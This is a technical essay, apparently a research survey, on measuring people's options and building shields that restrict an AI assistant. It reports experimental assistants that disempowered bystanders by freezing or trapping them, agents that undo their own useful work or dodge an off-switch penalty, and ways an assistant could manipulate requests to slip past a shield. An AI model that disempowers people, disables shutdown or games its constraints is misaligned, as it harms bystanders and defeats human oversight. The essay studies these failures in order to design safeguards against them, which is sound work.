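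Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some possible goal, so staying in the current state always contributes a full 1 to the sum. Including it raises the score of the 90% buttons from 0.70 bits to 1.39 and ensures that the score is never negative. A floor of one bit would therefore permit these buttons if staying put counts as a goal and forbid them if it doesn't.

The measures can also rank two situations in different orders. For example, a person might have a choice of two trains with fixed destinations, or of two buses that each go to one of two towns at the toss of a coin, with four possible towns in all. Replacing the trains with the buses raises the count from 2 to 4. Empowerment stays at one bit, since the town still reveals which bus the person took. Goal-based power falls from one bit to zero. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*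 (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the theory, uses the same comparison between sure outcomes and coin tosses to justify a $\zeta$ above 1.

Such disagreements also arise in random environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 of them, with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score derived from goal-based power (with $\zeta = 1$). The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired.

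### Many trivial options and one vital one

In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant can make one of two interfaces respond to a person for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person attain any of four goals. It allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, because the person either attains one of the four goals at one of the three steps or attains none. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore offers the board. The second interface scores higher on goal-based power, with two bits, because the board makes every goal unattainable.

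But this works only because the designers had already decided that the switches were trivial and left them off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham worry that such a list could distort the measure, for instance by splitting one goal into many variants, and suggest making every state a goal in models that branch like a tree. Under that rule, ignoring discounting, the board would again score higher, by about 9.2 bits to 4.8.

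Even with a sensible list of goals, the measure counts every goal equally. Suppose a person can attain eight goals for certain, one of which is to call a doctor. If an assistant removes that goal and adds two new ringtones the person can choose, the score rises from 3 bits to 3.17. The measure's preference for reliability can make this problem worse. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of walking again and an 80% chance of a tidy kitchen. Moving ten percentage points from the first to the second raises the sum inside the logarithm from 0.73 to 0.85. The axiom requires this result, but I doubt many patients would accept it.

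Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could weight the goals by a model of what the person wants, but this brings back the guessing that option measures were meant to avoid. A simpler remedy is for the shield to leave the sum unchanged and set a separate minimum for the person's capability to achieve each vital goal, such as calling a doctor or leaving the building.

More options can also lower goal-based power, because people make mistakes when they choose from long menus. Suppose a person picks the intended item from a menu of $k$ with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about $e^{\beta} - 1$ items, or 19 for $\beta = 3$. A menu of 100 scores 1.5 bits, less than the 1.8 bits of a menu of five. This measure is a reasonable guide for designing a menu, but a shield that used it would let an assistant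 delete 81 of a person's 100 options, because the deletion would raise the person's score.

People also give up options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the leader would have had few options inside. Du and colleagues' method also blocked it at horizons of 3 and 12 steps, but not at 1. Any rule based on these measures has to leave people free to reduce their own options.

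### Options that depend on knowledge or on other people

The measures differ in whether they count an option the person doesn't know about, such as an emergency exit behind a curtain. Empowerment counts the exit because it takes the best case over all possible actions. Effective empowerment and discrete choice don't count it if the person would never go there. Goal-based power counts it only if the human behaviour model assumes that a person who wants to leave would look behind the curtain.

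If an assistant bricks up an exit, empowerment falls, but a measure based on the person's current behaviour may not change. That measure does fall if the assistant instead removes the sign pointing to the exit, while empowerment may not change. A shield could guard against both by computing the score twice, once for the person as they are and once for someone who knows every exit, and requiring both scores to stay high enough, though nobody seems to have tried this.

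A person's power depends on their trust in the assistant as well as on their knowledge. In the 2025 version of their theory, Heitzig and Potham model a person who expects the assistant to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Such a person may avoid a useful option for fear of what the assistant will do, so a binding promise from the assistant can increase the person's power.

Some options exist only while someone else cooperates. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, so the leader can't reach the far side alone. Goal-based power counts such an option in full if the assistant's policy is to keep holding the door open. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small chance at every step that the assistant stops working. A shield could go further and count only what the person could do without the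 assistant, which is safer but gives the assistant no credit for options it helps keep open.

The opposite error is to credit a person with changes that someone else makes. If a helper moves at random, the combined state of leader and helper becomes more varied, although the leader has gained no options. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore compute entropic choice with the helper's actions held fixed. Yang and colleagues describe a related weakness of measures that record only which states remain reachable. If somebody else now decides when a person gets to a place, those measures stay the same because the place is still reachable, but empowerment falls because the person has lost control over getting there.

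### Whose options count

Yang and colleagues found that bystanders lost empowerment in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated grids with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls, and boxes that only the assistant can move. The main experiment used grids of five by five cells. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, which reappeared elsewhere whenever they reached it. Only the assistant learned, and its reward did not include the bystander in either of its two versions. One version received a reward for the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

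The experiment tested four types of assistant, each on 100 randomly generated layouts. A layout counted as disempowering if the bystander's total effective empowerment over the run, with later steps discounted, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of disempowering layouts.

| Type of assistant | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
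|---|---|---|
| Stands on the grid, can push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Stands on the grid, can push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Not on the grid, can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Not on the grid, can also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two assistants faced the same layouts, so the differences within a row come from what they learned to do. These differences were statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals may have treated the bystander's movements as noise and used freezing to remove that noise. The other assistant's score was already calculated on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so that assistant had less reason to interfere.

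The 96% figure is strong evidence, but the middling figures are weaker. The definition counts any drop, however small, and an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could show a drop in about half the layouts by chance. The two lowest figures suggest that the bystander was often better off than with a random assistant. In the last row, a random assistant would presumably freeze the bystander sometimes, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. The estimate of empowerment is also rough, since it fixes a person's first move and then assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random.

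What the assistants did in the worst layouts is more instructive than the rates:

- The assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run.
- The assistant that could push and pull arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run.
- The assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
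- The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

A shield whose rule covers only the user's options would permit the harm in all four cases, because the user loses no options when the bystander can't move. Adding the bystander to the rule would let the shield block the harmful moves in three of these cases. The trapped bystander is harder to protect, because the harm comes from the assistant failing to act, so there is no harmful move to block. If the bystander starts below the floor, the run also starts outside the winning region. The shield would have to require the assistant to move the box, as the shield in the flat could require it to bring the trolley back.

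Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 separate layouts, in which each person had to collect a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly.

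A sum also lets an assistant trade one person's options for another's. Heitzig and Potham limit such trades by combining individual powers as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least. With $\xi = 3$, no gain to seven other people who start with one bit each can make up for reducing one person from one bit to zero. A gain to a larger group still could. A separate floor for each person rules out any such trade below the floor, and it should cost the user less than a joint objective does, since it restricts the assistant only when somebody's options are at risk. No experiment has tested that yet.

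Setting a separate floor for each bystander requires a list of the bystanders and what each of them can do. Yang and colleagues raise the same difficulty for their joint objective, which requires information about every bystander's possible actions. This information is easy to supply in a five-by-five grid, but the scheduling assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms may affect colleagues it has no record of, so the rule can't account for their options.

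## Turning an option measure into a rule a shield can enforce

An option measure assigns a number to every state, but a shield needs a yes or no for every action. There are several ways to get from one to the other. Let $m(s)$ be the number of options a person has in state $s$. An option floor requires

$$m(s_{t+1}) \geq c$$

for some fixed number $c$. A loss limit requires the person to keep most of what they had one step earlier:

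$$m(s_{t+1}) \geq (1-p)\, m(s_t).$$

A comparison with a reference policy requires

$$m(s_{t+1}) \geq (1-p)\, m(s^{\text{ref}}_{t+1}),$$

where $s^{\text{ref}}_{t+1}$ is the state that the reference policy would have produced.

### Floors and loss limits

A floor is the easiest rule to compute and explain, and it suits people who have few options to spare, but it protects everyone else much less. With a floor of three, an assistant may take 997 options from someone who has 1,000. A floor of 800 would protect that person, but no shield could enforce it for someone who has 700 and no way to gain more.

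Designers could instead tie the floor to each person's starting value. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that their long-term measure of human power never fall below its starting value, or that it never fall at all. They warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and instead study an assistant that pursues the measure as a goal. A ban on any decrease would also stop an assistant from lending someone a car for the weekend, because taking the car back would lower the measure.

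A loss limit protects people however many options they have, but the losses compound. If an assistant may remove 5% of a person's options at each step, the person could have only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of them left after 20 steps, and about 0.6% after 100. The unit also matters. If options are measured in bits, someone with 1,024 options has 10 bits, and a 5% limit lets the assistant remove half a bit, or about 300 options, in the first step. After 20 steps, each removing 5% of the remaining bits, the person would have about 12 options.

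A running total would prevent this. The shield starts with a budget of, say, two bits, subtracts every loss and blocks any action that could reduce the person's options by more than the remaining budget. If it rounds losses up to the next tenth of a bit, the remaining budget can take only 21 values, so the shield's model needs 21 times as many states. The budget has to refill at some point, though, or an assistant that runs for a long time will eventually be unable to do anything that reduces the person's options.

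### Compared with what?

A loss limit counts every loss against the assistant, whatever causes it. If a shop closes and the person loses 10% of their options as a result, the assistant breaks a 5% limit no matter what it does.

Penalizing an agent for lost options can make it interfere with other people. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square and could get there without touching the dish. Some versions of the agent were penalized if they could reach fewer states than at the start. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so these agents took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

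One fix is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this comparison can also lead the agent to undo its own useful work. In a second grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescue counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A shield that made this comparison would let an assistant get someone a spare key and later throw it away, since the person would be no worse off than if the assistant had never acted.

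Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, make a fresh comparison at every step instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalizes any change in how well it could do on them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest return the agent could still expect on reward function $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The reward functions can be random, and five were enough in the tests on small grids.

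Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, can use the same stepwise baseline. It averages the losses over all states $x$:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big),$$

where $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from its current state $s$ to $x$, and $s'$ is the state it would be in had it done nothing in the last step. With this baseline, agents left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

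Both methods measure what the agent can do, so a shield would have to measure the person's options instead. It could still borrow the idea of adding up losses one by one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing two totals can miss a loss when a gain offsets it. If an agent puts a vase on the belt in place of the sushi, the agent's empowerment may stay the same although the vase will break. A shield that compared totals would similarly let an assistant exchange someone's violin for a second bicycle. Adding up only the losses would block that exchange, but it would also block replacing an old phone with a better one.

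A shield shouldn't penalize gains in a person's options. Turner and colleagues penalize gains in the agent's own abilities because an agent that avoids a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. If the shield measures the person's options instead, being able to switch the assistant off can be one of them, so disabling the switch counts as a loss. Penalizing gains in those options would mostly prevent the assistant from helping.

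A more serious difficulty is that a rule that uses doing nothing as its reference policy never requires the assistant to act. Such a rule would have let the assistant in Disempower-Grid leave the bystander trapped in a corner. Doing nothing can also be a very poor standard, as Krakovna and colleagues show with an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty by comparison. Following the road would be a better reference, but they note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task.

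The table applies the rules to five invented cases. The last two columns use doing nothing as the reference policy, one for the current step and the other for the whole run.

| What happens | Floor of 3 | At most 5% lost per step | At most 5% below doing nothing this step | At most 5% below never having acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action cuts 1,000 options to 10 | permits | blocks | blocks | blocks |
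| Twenty actions each remove 5% | permits | permits | permits | permits only the first |
| A shop closes, which removes 10% | permits | no action complies | permits | permits |
| The assistant could prevent a fall from 1,000 options to 1 | requires it to act | requires it to act | permits inaction | permits inaction |
| The assistant adds 100 options to 1,000, then removes them in one step | permits | blocks | blocks | permits |

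No single rule gives a satisfactory answer in every row. The most promising combination is a floor and a budget for losses, with losses measured at each step against doing nothing. The floor requires the assistant to prevent the worst outcomes, and the budget protects people who are far above the floor.

A shield would also avoid a weakness of penalties. Overman and Bayati (2026) write in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often violations occur. Their own method therefore adjusts the weight while the agent runs. However, a shield can be too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. A floor on the number of options is more forgiving,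 since it would let the agent break the eggs if enough options remained.

### A possibility is not an event

The shields described so far mostly enforce rules in linear temporal logic, which are true or false of a run, meaning one complete sequence of states. Whether a person can reach the study depends on what could happen, so a single run may not settle it. Imagine two flats that differ only in whether the study door opens when pushed. In both, a person spends the day in the kitchen and never tries the door. The two runs are identical, so any rule about runs is either true of both or false of both, even though the person can reach the study in only one of the flats.

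The closest rule about runs would require the person to visit the study again and again, so a shield would have to get people into the study whether or not they wanted to go. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) explains the difference using marked states, which are states that designers have singled out as important. A system is non-blocking if it can always still reach a marked state. Liveness is a stronger property, which requires that the system will return to a marked state infinitely often.

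The terms come from supervisory control, a branch of engineering that has developed since the 1980s. It computes supervisors, which resemble shields, for systems such as production lines. A non-blocking supervisor ensures, for example, that the robots and conveyors can always still finish the product. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, write this requirement in a logic of branching time as

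$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,q,$$

which means that on all paths and at every point, there exists some path to a state where $q$ holds. They show that if any strategy can enforce such a formula, there is a unique most permissive one, and it depends only on the current state.

The obliging game is an even closer precedent. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) explains that a system might satisfy its specification trivially by preventing most interaction with its environment. An obliging game therefore requires the system to guarantee its own goal while always leaving a way for it and its environment to achieve a second goal together. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) describes this as a thought experiment in which the plant (the system under control) may at any moment hand all its future choices to the controller,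 which must then be able to produce a run that fulfils the plant's own requirement.

If the second goal is something the person might want, this comes close to protecting an option. But one successful run satisfies the requirement, whereas a person's options are alternatives that often exclude each other. Branching-time formulas could list the alternatives separately, but they don't express quantities such as bits of empowerment.

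### Labels first, then the rule

A computation in two stages avoids the problem:

1. For every state $s$ in the model, compute the option measure $m(s)$ and attach it to the state as a label.
2. Treat the label as an ordinary fact about the state, like the water level in a tank. Mark every state with a label below $c$ as a breach of the rule, and run the backward algorithm to find the winning region.

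The trolley example already worked this way, since its table listed the rooms in reach before the algorithm started. All the branching is in the labels, so the shield only has to enforce $\mathbf{G}(m \geq c)$, a rule about runs. The method combines existing parts, but most of the computation may move to the first stage, which for goal-based power has to calculate the person's chance of attaining every goal from every state.

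The August 2026 paper by Cano and colleagues helps with the second stage by proving that the rules its shields enforce can express any condition on $k+1$ consecutive states, given a memory of $k$ past states. Because labels depend only on states, this covers any limit on losses per step or over the last $k$ steps. The paper also shows that the computation can be much faster than its worst case. If each state has at most $B$ possible successors and predecessors, the time grows as $|S| \cdot B^k \cdot |A|$ instead of $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$. With 10,000 states, ten neighbours for each and $k = 3$, the first expression is a billion times smaller than the second.

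The paper doesn't cover possibilities, so the labels have to come from elsewhere. A record of past states also can't show what would have happened if the assistant had never acted. That comparison requires the model to include a second copy of the world in which the assistant does nothing, which turns 10,000 states into as many as 100 million pairs. The stepwise comparison takes much less computation. The current state and the proposed action determine both sides of the comparison, so the program can delete the offending actions before the backward algorithm starts.

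The first stage also needs a different kind of model. Unrealistic possibilities in the water tank model only made the shield more cautious, but with labels they can make it less cautious. If the model allows for a housemate who might leave the study unlocked, but the real housemate never does, the study counts as an option even though the person can't get in. Ehlers and colleagues note that a formula about what is possible may hold in an environment that can do anything and fail in a more restrictive one.

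Labels should therefore come from a model that contains only what the person can rely on, while the backward algorithm needs a model that contains everything that might go wrong. Anand and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for shields that enforce liveness, and describe combining both kinds of model in one abstraction as a challenge for future work.

### When an option depends on the assistant

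Suppose only the assistant can open the study door. Whether the study counts as an option depends on whether the assistant will open the door when the person asks. That depends on which actions the shield permits, which in turn depends on the labels, so the calculation is circular.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty for disabling an off switch can depend heavily on what the calculation assumes the agent will do later. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only extra reward function gives it one point for every step it stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points, so disabling the switch ought to incur a penalty of 250. But if the agent disables it in the first step, the penalty is only 1, because the calculation assumes that an agent that did nothing in the first step would disable the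 switch in the next. The penalty is large again if the calculation assumes that the agent would keep doing nothing.

A cautious designer could count only what the person could do if the assistant were as obstructive as possible. This removes the circularity, but it can make the rule impossible to satisfy. Even when the trolley stands in the alcove, the most obstructive assistant could push it to the ramp, which would leave the person with two rooms. Every position would then be labelled two, so no shield could guarantee three rooms, although the earlier shield did.

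Alternatively, the designer could fix a default behaviour for the assistant and calculate all labels as if the assistant followed it from now on. If the default is doing nothing, the study counts only when it is open. If the default is opening doors on request, the study counts even when locked, but the shield must then make sure that the assistant opens it when asked.

The remaining approach is to repeat the calculation until the labels stop changing. The program first counts every option the assistant could make available, computes a shield, and deletes the actions the shield blocks. It then recalculates the labels without those actions. Each round can only remove actions and lower labels, so the process must end. The result fits how supervisory control treats the problem, since *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines non-blocking for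 the plant and its supervisor together.

One round of labelling isn't always enough. Suppose the study is locked and the key is so worn that it might snap in the lock and seal the room for good. The first round counts the study as an option because the assistant might get the door open. The shield then blocks any use of the key, since trying it could seal the room. From then on nobody can open the door, but the label still includes the study. Ehlers and colleagues use a procedure in their proof that labels the states only once, which here would allow the assistant to wait outside the locked door forever. A second round corrects the label and shows that no shield can keep the study available from this starting point.

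Even settled labels count an option as open if the assistant may allow it, whether or not it ever does. A person could ask for the study every day and the assistant could decline each time. One could instead count only the options that remain whichever permitted action the assistant takes, but the result can then depend on where the calculation starts. If it starts with all the trolley's moves permitted, every label is two, which is below the floor of three. If it starts with the trolley standing still and adds a move only when all labels stay at three or more, the result is the earlier shield.

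Heitzig and Potham's theory has the same circularity, because a person's capability depends on the assistant's own policy. They assume that no state ever recurs, so a program can work backwards from the end. At each point it needs only the assistant's later behaviour, which it has already computed. A shield with a fixed end date could do the same, but it would still have to make an assumption about which permitted actions the assistant will choose.

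Doing nothing seems the best default for most purposes because the labels are then easy to explain and don't depend on the shield. Options that need the assistant's help can go on a separate list, with a rule that the assistant must help within a set number of steps.

### Short dips and impossible floors

A strict floor also blocks harmless interruptions. While an assistant replaces a lock, nobody can use the room behind it, and while it updates a computer, the owner can't open files. A more practical rule would let the person fall below the floor for at most $k$ steps in a row. Cano and colleagues' method could enforce this, but a counter takes less computation. It counts the steps since the person was last at or above the floor, so the model needs at most $k+1$ times as many states. The backward algorithm then lets the assistant remove the old lock only if it is certain to fit the new one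 in time.

With $k = 9$, an assistant could exploit such a rule by keeping a person below the floor for nine steps, restoring the options for one and starting again, so that the person would have them only 10% of the time. The rule should also limit the total time below the floor over a longer period. Some options shouldn't dip at all, such as access to a phone during a heart attack, even though ten minutes without one is usually a minor nuisance.

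The rule also needs a deadline. Without one, it requires only that the options eventually recover, and no finite run can break it, because the assistant can always restore them later. The shields that Anand and colleagues built can enforce this kind of rule, but the rule still sets no date for the recovery.

Sometimes no action can keep the floor. A person may start below it, or fall below it through illness or a closed road. The ordinary backward algorithm then reports only that the state is outside the winning region, which gives the assistant no guidance. A small change makes it more informative. For every state, the program can compute the highest floor that the assistant could guarantee from there on:

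$$v_0(s) = m(s), \qquad v_{i+1}(s) = \min\Big(m(s),\ \max_a \min_{s' \in T(s,a)} v_i(s')\Big).$$

It repeats the second formula until the values stop changing. For the trolley, the result is 4 in the alcove, 3 in the side passage, and 2 on the ramp and in the hallway. The shield then permits an action only if every possible next state has a value of at least $\min(c, v(s))$. The assistant always has at least one permitted action.

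This rule stops a bad situation from getting worse, but it doesn't require the assistant to improve the situation. To require improvement, the designer has to add a recovery deadline wherever recovery is possible.

### When the person wants fewer options

So far, every loss of options has counted as a harm. But people ask friends to lock away their car keys before a party, sign leases that tie them down for years and throw out letters they never want to read again. This leads to an objection to any strict shield:

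1. A strict shield blocks every action by the assistant that could take a person below the floor, whoever wants it.
2. People sometimes ask for such actions and understand what they are giving up.
3. Competent adults are entitled to give up their own options and to get help with it.
4. A strict shield therefore overrides choices that people are entitled to make.

The objection's first premise is true by definition, though a low floor would rarely affect anyone with many options. The second is hard to deny. Someone could question the third, since few legal systems would enforce a contract to become another person's slave, but the objection relies only on ordinary cases such as keys and leases.

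The argument only weakly supports its conclusion, because a shield restricts the assistant, and the person can still lock up the keys without help. But the objection is strongest for the people who need an assistant most, because the difference between refusing to help someone and stopping them shrinks as people rely more on their assistants. It disappears for someone who can't physically reach the key cabinet.

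The simplest approach is to exempt reductions that the person has requested. The shield could store each request as part of the state and not count any loss that the request covers. But the assistant could then get around the shield by influencing what people ask for. For example, it could recommend a contract without mentioning the notice period, or ask for permission late at night. Requests can also be vague. Someone who asks an assistant to clear out old files may not realize that one of them is the only copy of a will.

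Another reply is to count self-binding as an option, but this doesn't help once the person has made the choice. In Heitzig and Potham's theory, "the keys stay locked away until morning" can be one of the person's goals, so an assistant that refused to lock them away would reduce the person's power. But suppose someone with the keys could drive to any of eight places tonight or have the keys locked away. That makes nine goals, or 3.17 bits. Locking the keys away leaves only one of these goals, or zero bits, so a floor of one bit would still block the request.

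A longer horizon changes the result, because a drunk driver who crashes tonight may lose most of their options for good. If locking up the keys prevents that, it preserves more options than it removes. This works for some cases of self-protection, but not for the letters, whose owner wants to be rid of them. A longer horizon can also justify paternalism. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't. By the same reasoning, an assistant could hide the keys of a sober person who drives badly and never asked for help.

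A third reply is to ask again before acting. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that carries out an order only after the person has given it $k$ times in a row. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, the best choice is $k = 2$. By their formula, the person's capability is 0.89 with one order, 0.96 with two and slightly less with three. Requiring two orders instead of one also lowers the chance that the assistant ends up doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%.

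These figures depend on mistakes being independent slips. Confirmation does little for someone who has fallen for a fraud and will say yes both times, or who approves every request without reading it. Delay can even defeat the purpose of a request. Someone who wants their keys locked away before a party needs the assistant to do it at once and to resist returning them at midnight. A shield that delays every loss of options and allows every gain immediately would lock the keys away late and return them as soon as the person asked.

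The objection seems to succeed against a shield that makes no exceptions. A better design would probably allow reductions that the person requests, immediately if they expire by themselves, and after a delay and a second confirmation if they are large and permanent. When a person sets a time limit on a restriction, the shield should enforce that limit even if they later change their mind, except in an emergency. With these exceptions, the shield can guarantee only that nobody falls below the floor without a request that it accepted as genuine. Judging whether a request is genuine requires a model of how people come to make requests, as well as a model of what they can do.

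## Minimal interference, permissiveness and accepted risk

The easiest way to build a correct shield is to ignore what the assistant proposes. *Towards Responsible AI* points out that a designer can pick any single policy that keeps the rule and have the shield impose it. In the flat with the trolley, such a shield could leave the trolley in the alcove forever. The person would always have four rooms, but the assistant would be useless. Designers therefore need a second requirement, which limits how much a shield may interfere.

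### Two definitions that coincide

Minimal interference concerns single actions. A shield has this property if it changes an action only when leaving it unchanged could break the rule.

A shield's permissiveness depends on which whole policies it preserves. Let $T(\pi)$ be the behaviour that results when a shield filters the policy $\pi$. The shield preserves $\pi$ if $T(\pi) = \pi$. One shield is more permissive than another if it preserves every policy that the other does and at least one more. Two shields can also be incomparable, with each preserving policies that the other changes.

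Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in every state. It is unique, and it is the union of all correct shields, so it permits an action whenever at least one of them does. It isn't obvious that such a union is correct. One shield may permit a move because it will insist on a particular follow-up, while another shield permits a different follow-up. For a rule that must never be broken, the argument runs as follows:

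1. If a correct shield permits an action, that action can lead only to states in the winning region. Otherwise the environment could force a breach, and the shield would not be correct.
2. After the action, the assistant is still in the winning region, and the same holds for its next action, whichever shield permitted it. A run that borrows its permissions from many shields therefore never leaves the region, so the union is correct.
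3. Any action that the union blocks could lead out of the winning region. Leaving it unchanged could break the rule, so the union interferes minimally.
4. Every correct shield has to block those same actions. No correct shield can be more permissive than the union.

The backward algorithm produces this shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the third step for environments that involve chance. Their shield relies only on the abstraction, so they construct a second environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and they give every development the abstraction allows a positive probability. If the shield let the blocked action through, this environment could break the rule no matter what the agent did next. The shield has no information that distinguishes this environment from the real one, so it has to block the action. A shield with a cruder abstraction therefore blocks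 more and still counts as minimally interfering.

Bloem and colleagues also want each correction to be as small as possible. Permissiveness doesn't measure this, because it only concerns policies that the shield leaves alone. If their traffic-light controller proposes green for both roads, the shield can switch either road to red, or both, and all three corrections are equally permissive. After a mistake, their shield may depart from the controller's output for at most $k$ steps in a row. If the controller makes another mistake during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

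### When a small risk is accepted

Almost anything an assistant does for someone carries some tiny risk to their options, so a classical shield, meaning one that tolerates no risk at all, could block nearly everything useful. The obvious remedy is to accept a small risk $\nu$:

$$\Pr(\text{the person ever falls below the option floor}) \leq \nu.$$

A policy is safe if it meets this limit. An ideal shield would make every policy safe and leave policies that are already safe unchanged. The classical shield achieves this for $\nu = 0$, but Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield does.

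In their main example, chance leads to one of two states, each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the threshold is 0.5. The same structure fits an assistant that deals with a person's post. Suppose that tomorrow either the landlord or the bank will write, with equal probability. The landlord offers to end the person's lease, and the bank offers to close their account. The assistant can show the person the letter or accept the offer at once, and accepting either offer puts the person below the option floor for good. The assistant then has four possible policies:

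| If the landlord writes | If the bank writes | Risk of falling below the floor | Safe for ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows the letter | shows the letter | 0 | yes |
| accepts | shows the letter | 0.5 | yes |
| shows the letter | accepts | 0.5 | yes |
| accepts | accepts | 1 | no |

Suppose the landlord writes and the assistant is about to accept. If the shield blocks the acceptance, it interferes with the safe policy of accepting only the landlord's offer. If the shield allows the acceptance, it must block acceptance whenever the bank writes, because otherwise it would allow an assistant that accepts every offer. But then it interferes with the policy of accepting only the bank's offer, which is also safe.

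The shield observes only the letter that arrives, but whether accepting is tolerable depends on what the assistant would have done with the other letter. Heck and colleagues show more generally that if a shield leaves several policies alone, it must also leave alone any mixture of them that, at every point of every run, has so far behaved like one of the originals. This is harmless when no risk is accepted, because if the mixture broke the rule in some run, one of the original policies would break it in that run too. But when some risk is accepted, a mixture can combine the dangerous half of one policy with the dangerous half of another.

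A threshold of 0.5 is far too high for losing one's home, but the same dilemma arises for $\nu = 0.1$ if there is only a one-in-five chance that any letter comes. Accepting one kind of offer then carries a risk of 0.1, and accepting both carries a risk of 0.2.

The theorem doesn't rule out a shield that finds out what the assistant would have done in other situations. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function of the run so far and the agent's proposed choice, including the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. They do not give the shield access to the rest of the policy. Developers could run a software assistant on an imaginary letter from the bank and show the shield the result. This would work if there were only two possible letters, provided the assistant behaved the same way in the test. But a real assistant could face millions of situations, and the shield would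 need to know what the assistant would do in every one that matters.

It is also odd to call the middle two policies safe. An assistant that always accepts the landlord's offer meets the limit only because the landlord might not have written. Once the letter arrives, the person is certain to lose the flat. A limit on total risk applies to the average over possible futures, so it does not guarantee the person's safety in any particular one.

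### Judging each action by itself

The usual probabilistic shield, called a δ-shield, avoids the question of other branches by looking only at the current state. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of a breach that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the lowest that remains achievable after action $a$. For a fixed $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield permits $a$ if

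$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \leq V_{\min}(s).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action's risk may be at most twice the lowest achievable risk. The shield permits only the safest actions at $\delta = 1$ and every action at $\delta = 0$.

In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, a δ-shield lets an agent exceed the accepted risk. Every run ends with an unavoidable 10% risk. Before that, the agent makes two decisions, and each time it can carry on safely or take an extra 10% risk. The total risk is 0.1 if it takes neither extra risk, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes both. If the accepted risk is 0.2, the agent may take one but not both. A δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits both, because it keeps no record of the risk already taken and each risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which is less than double.

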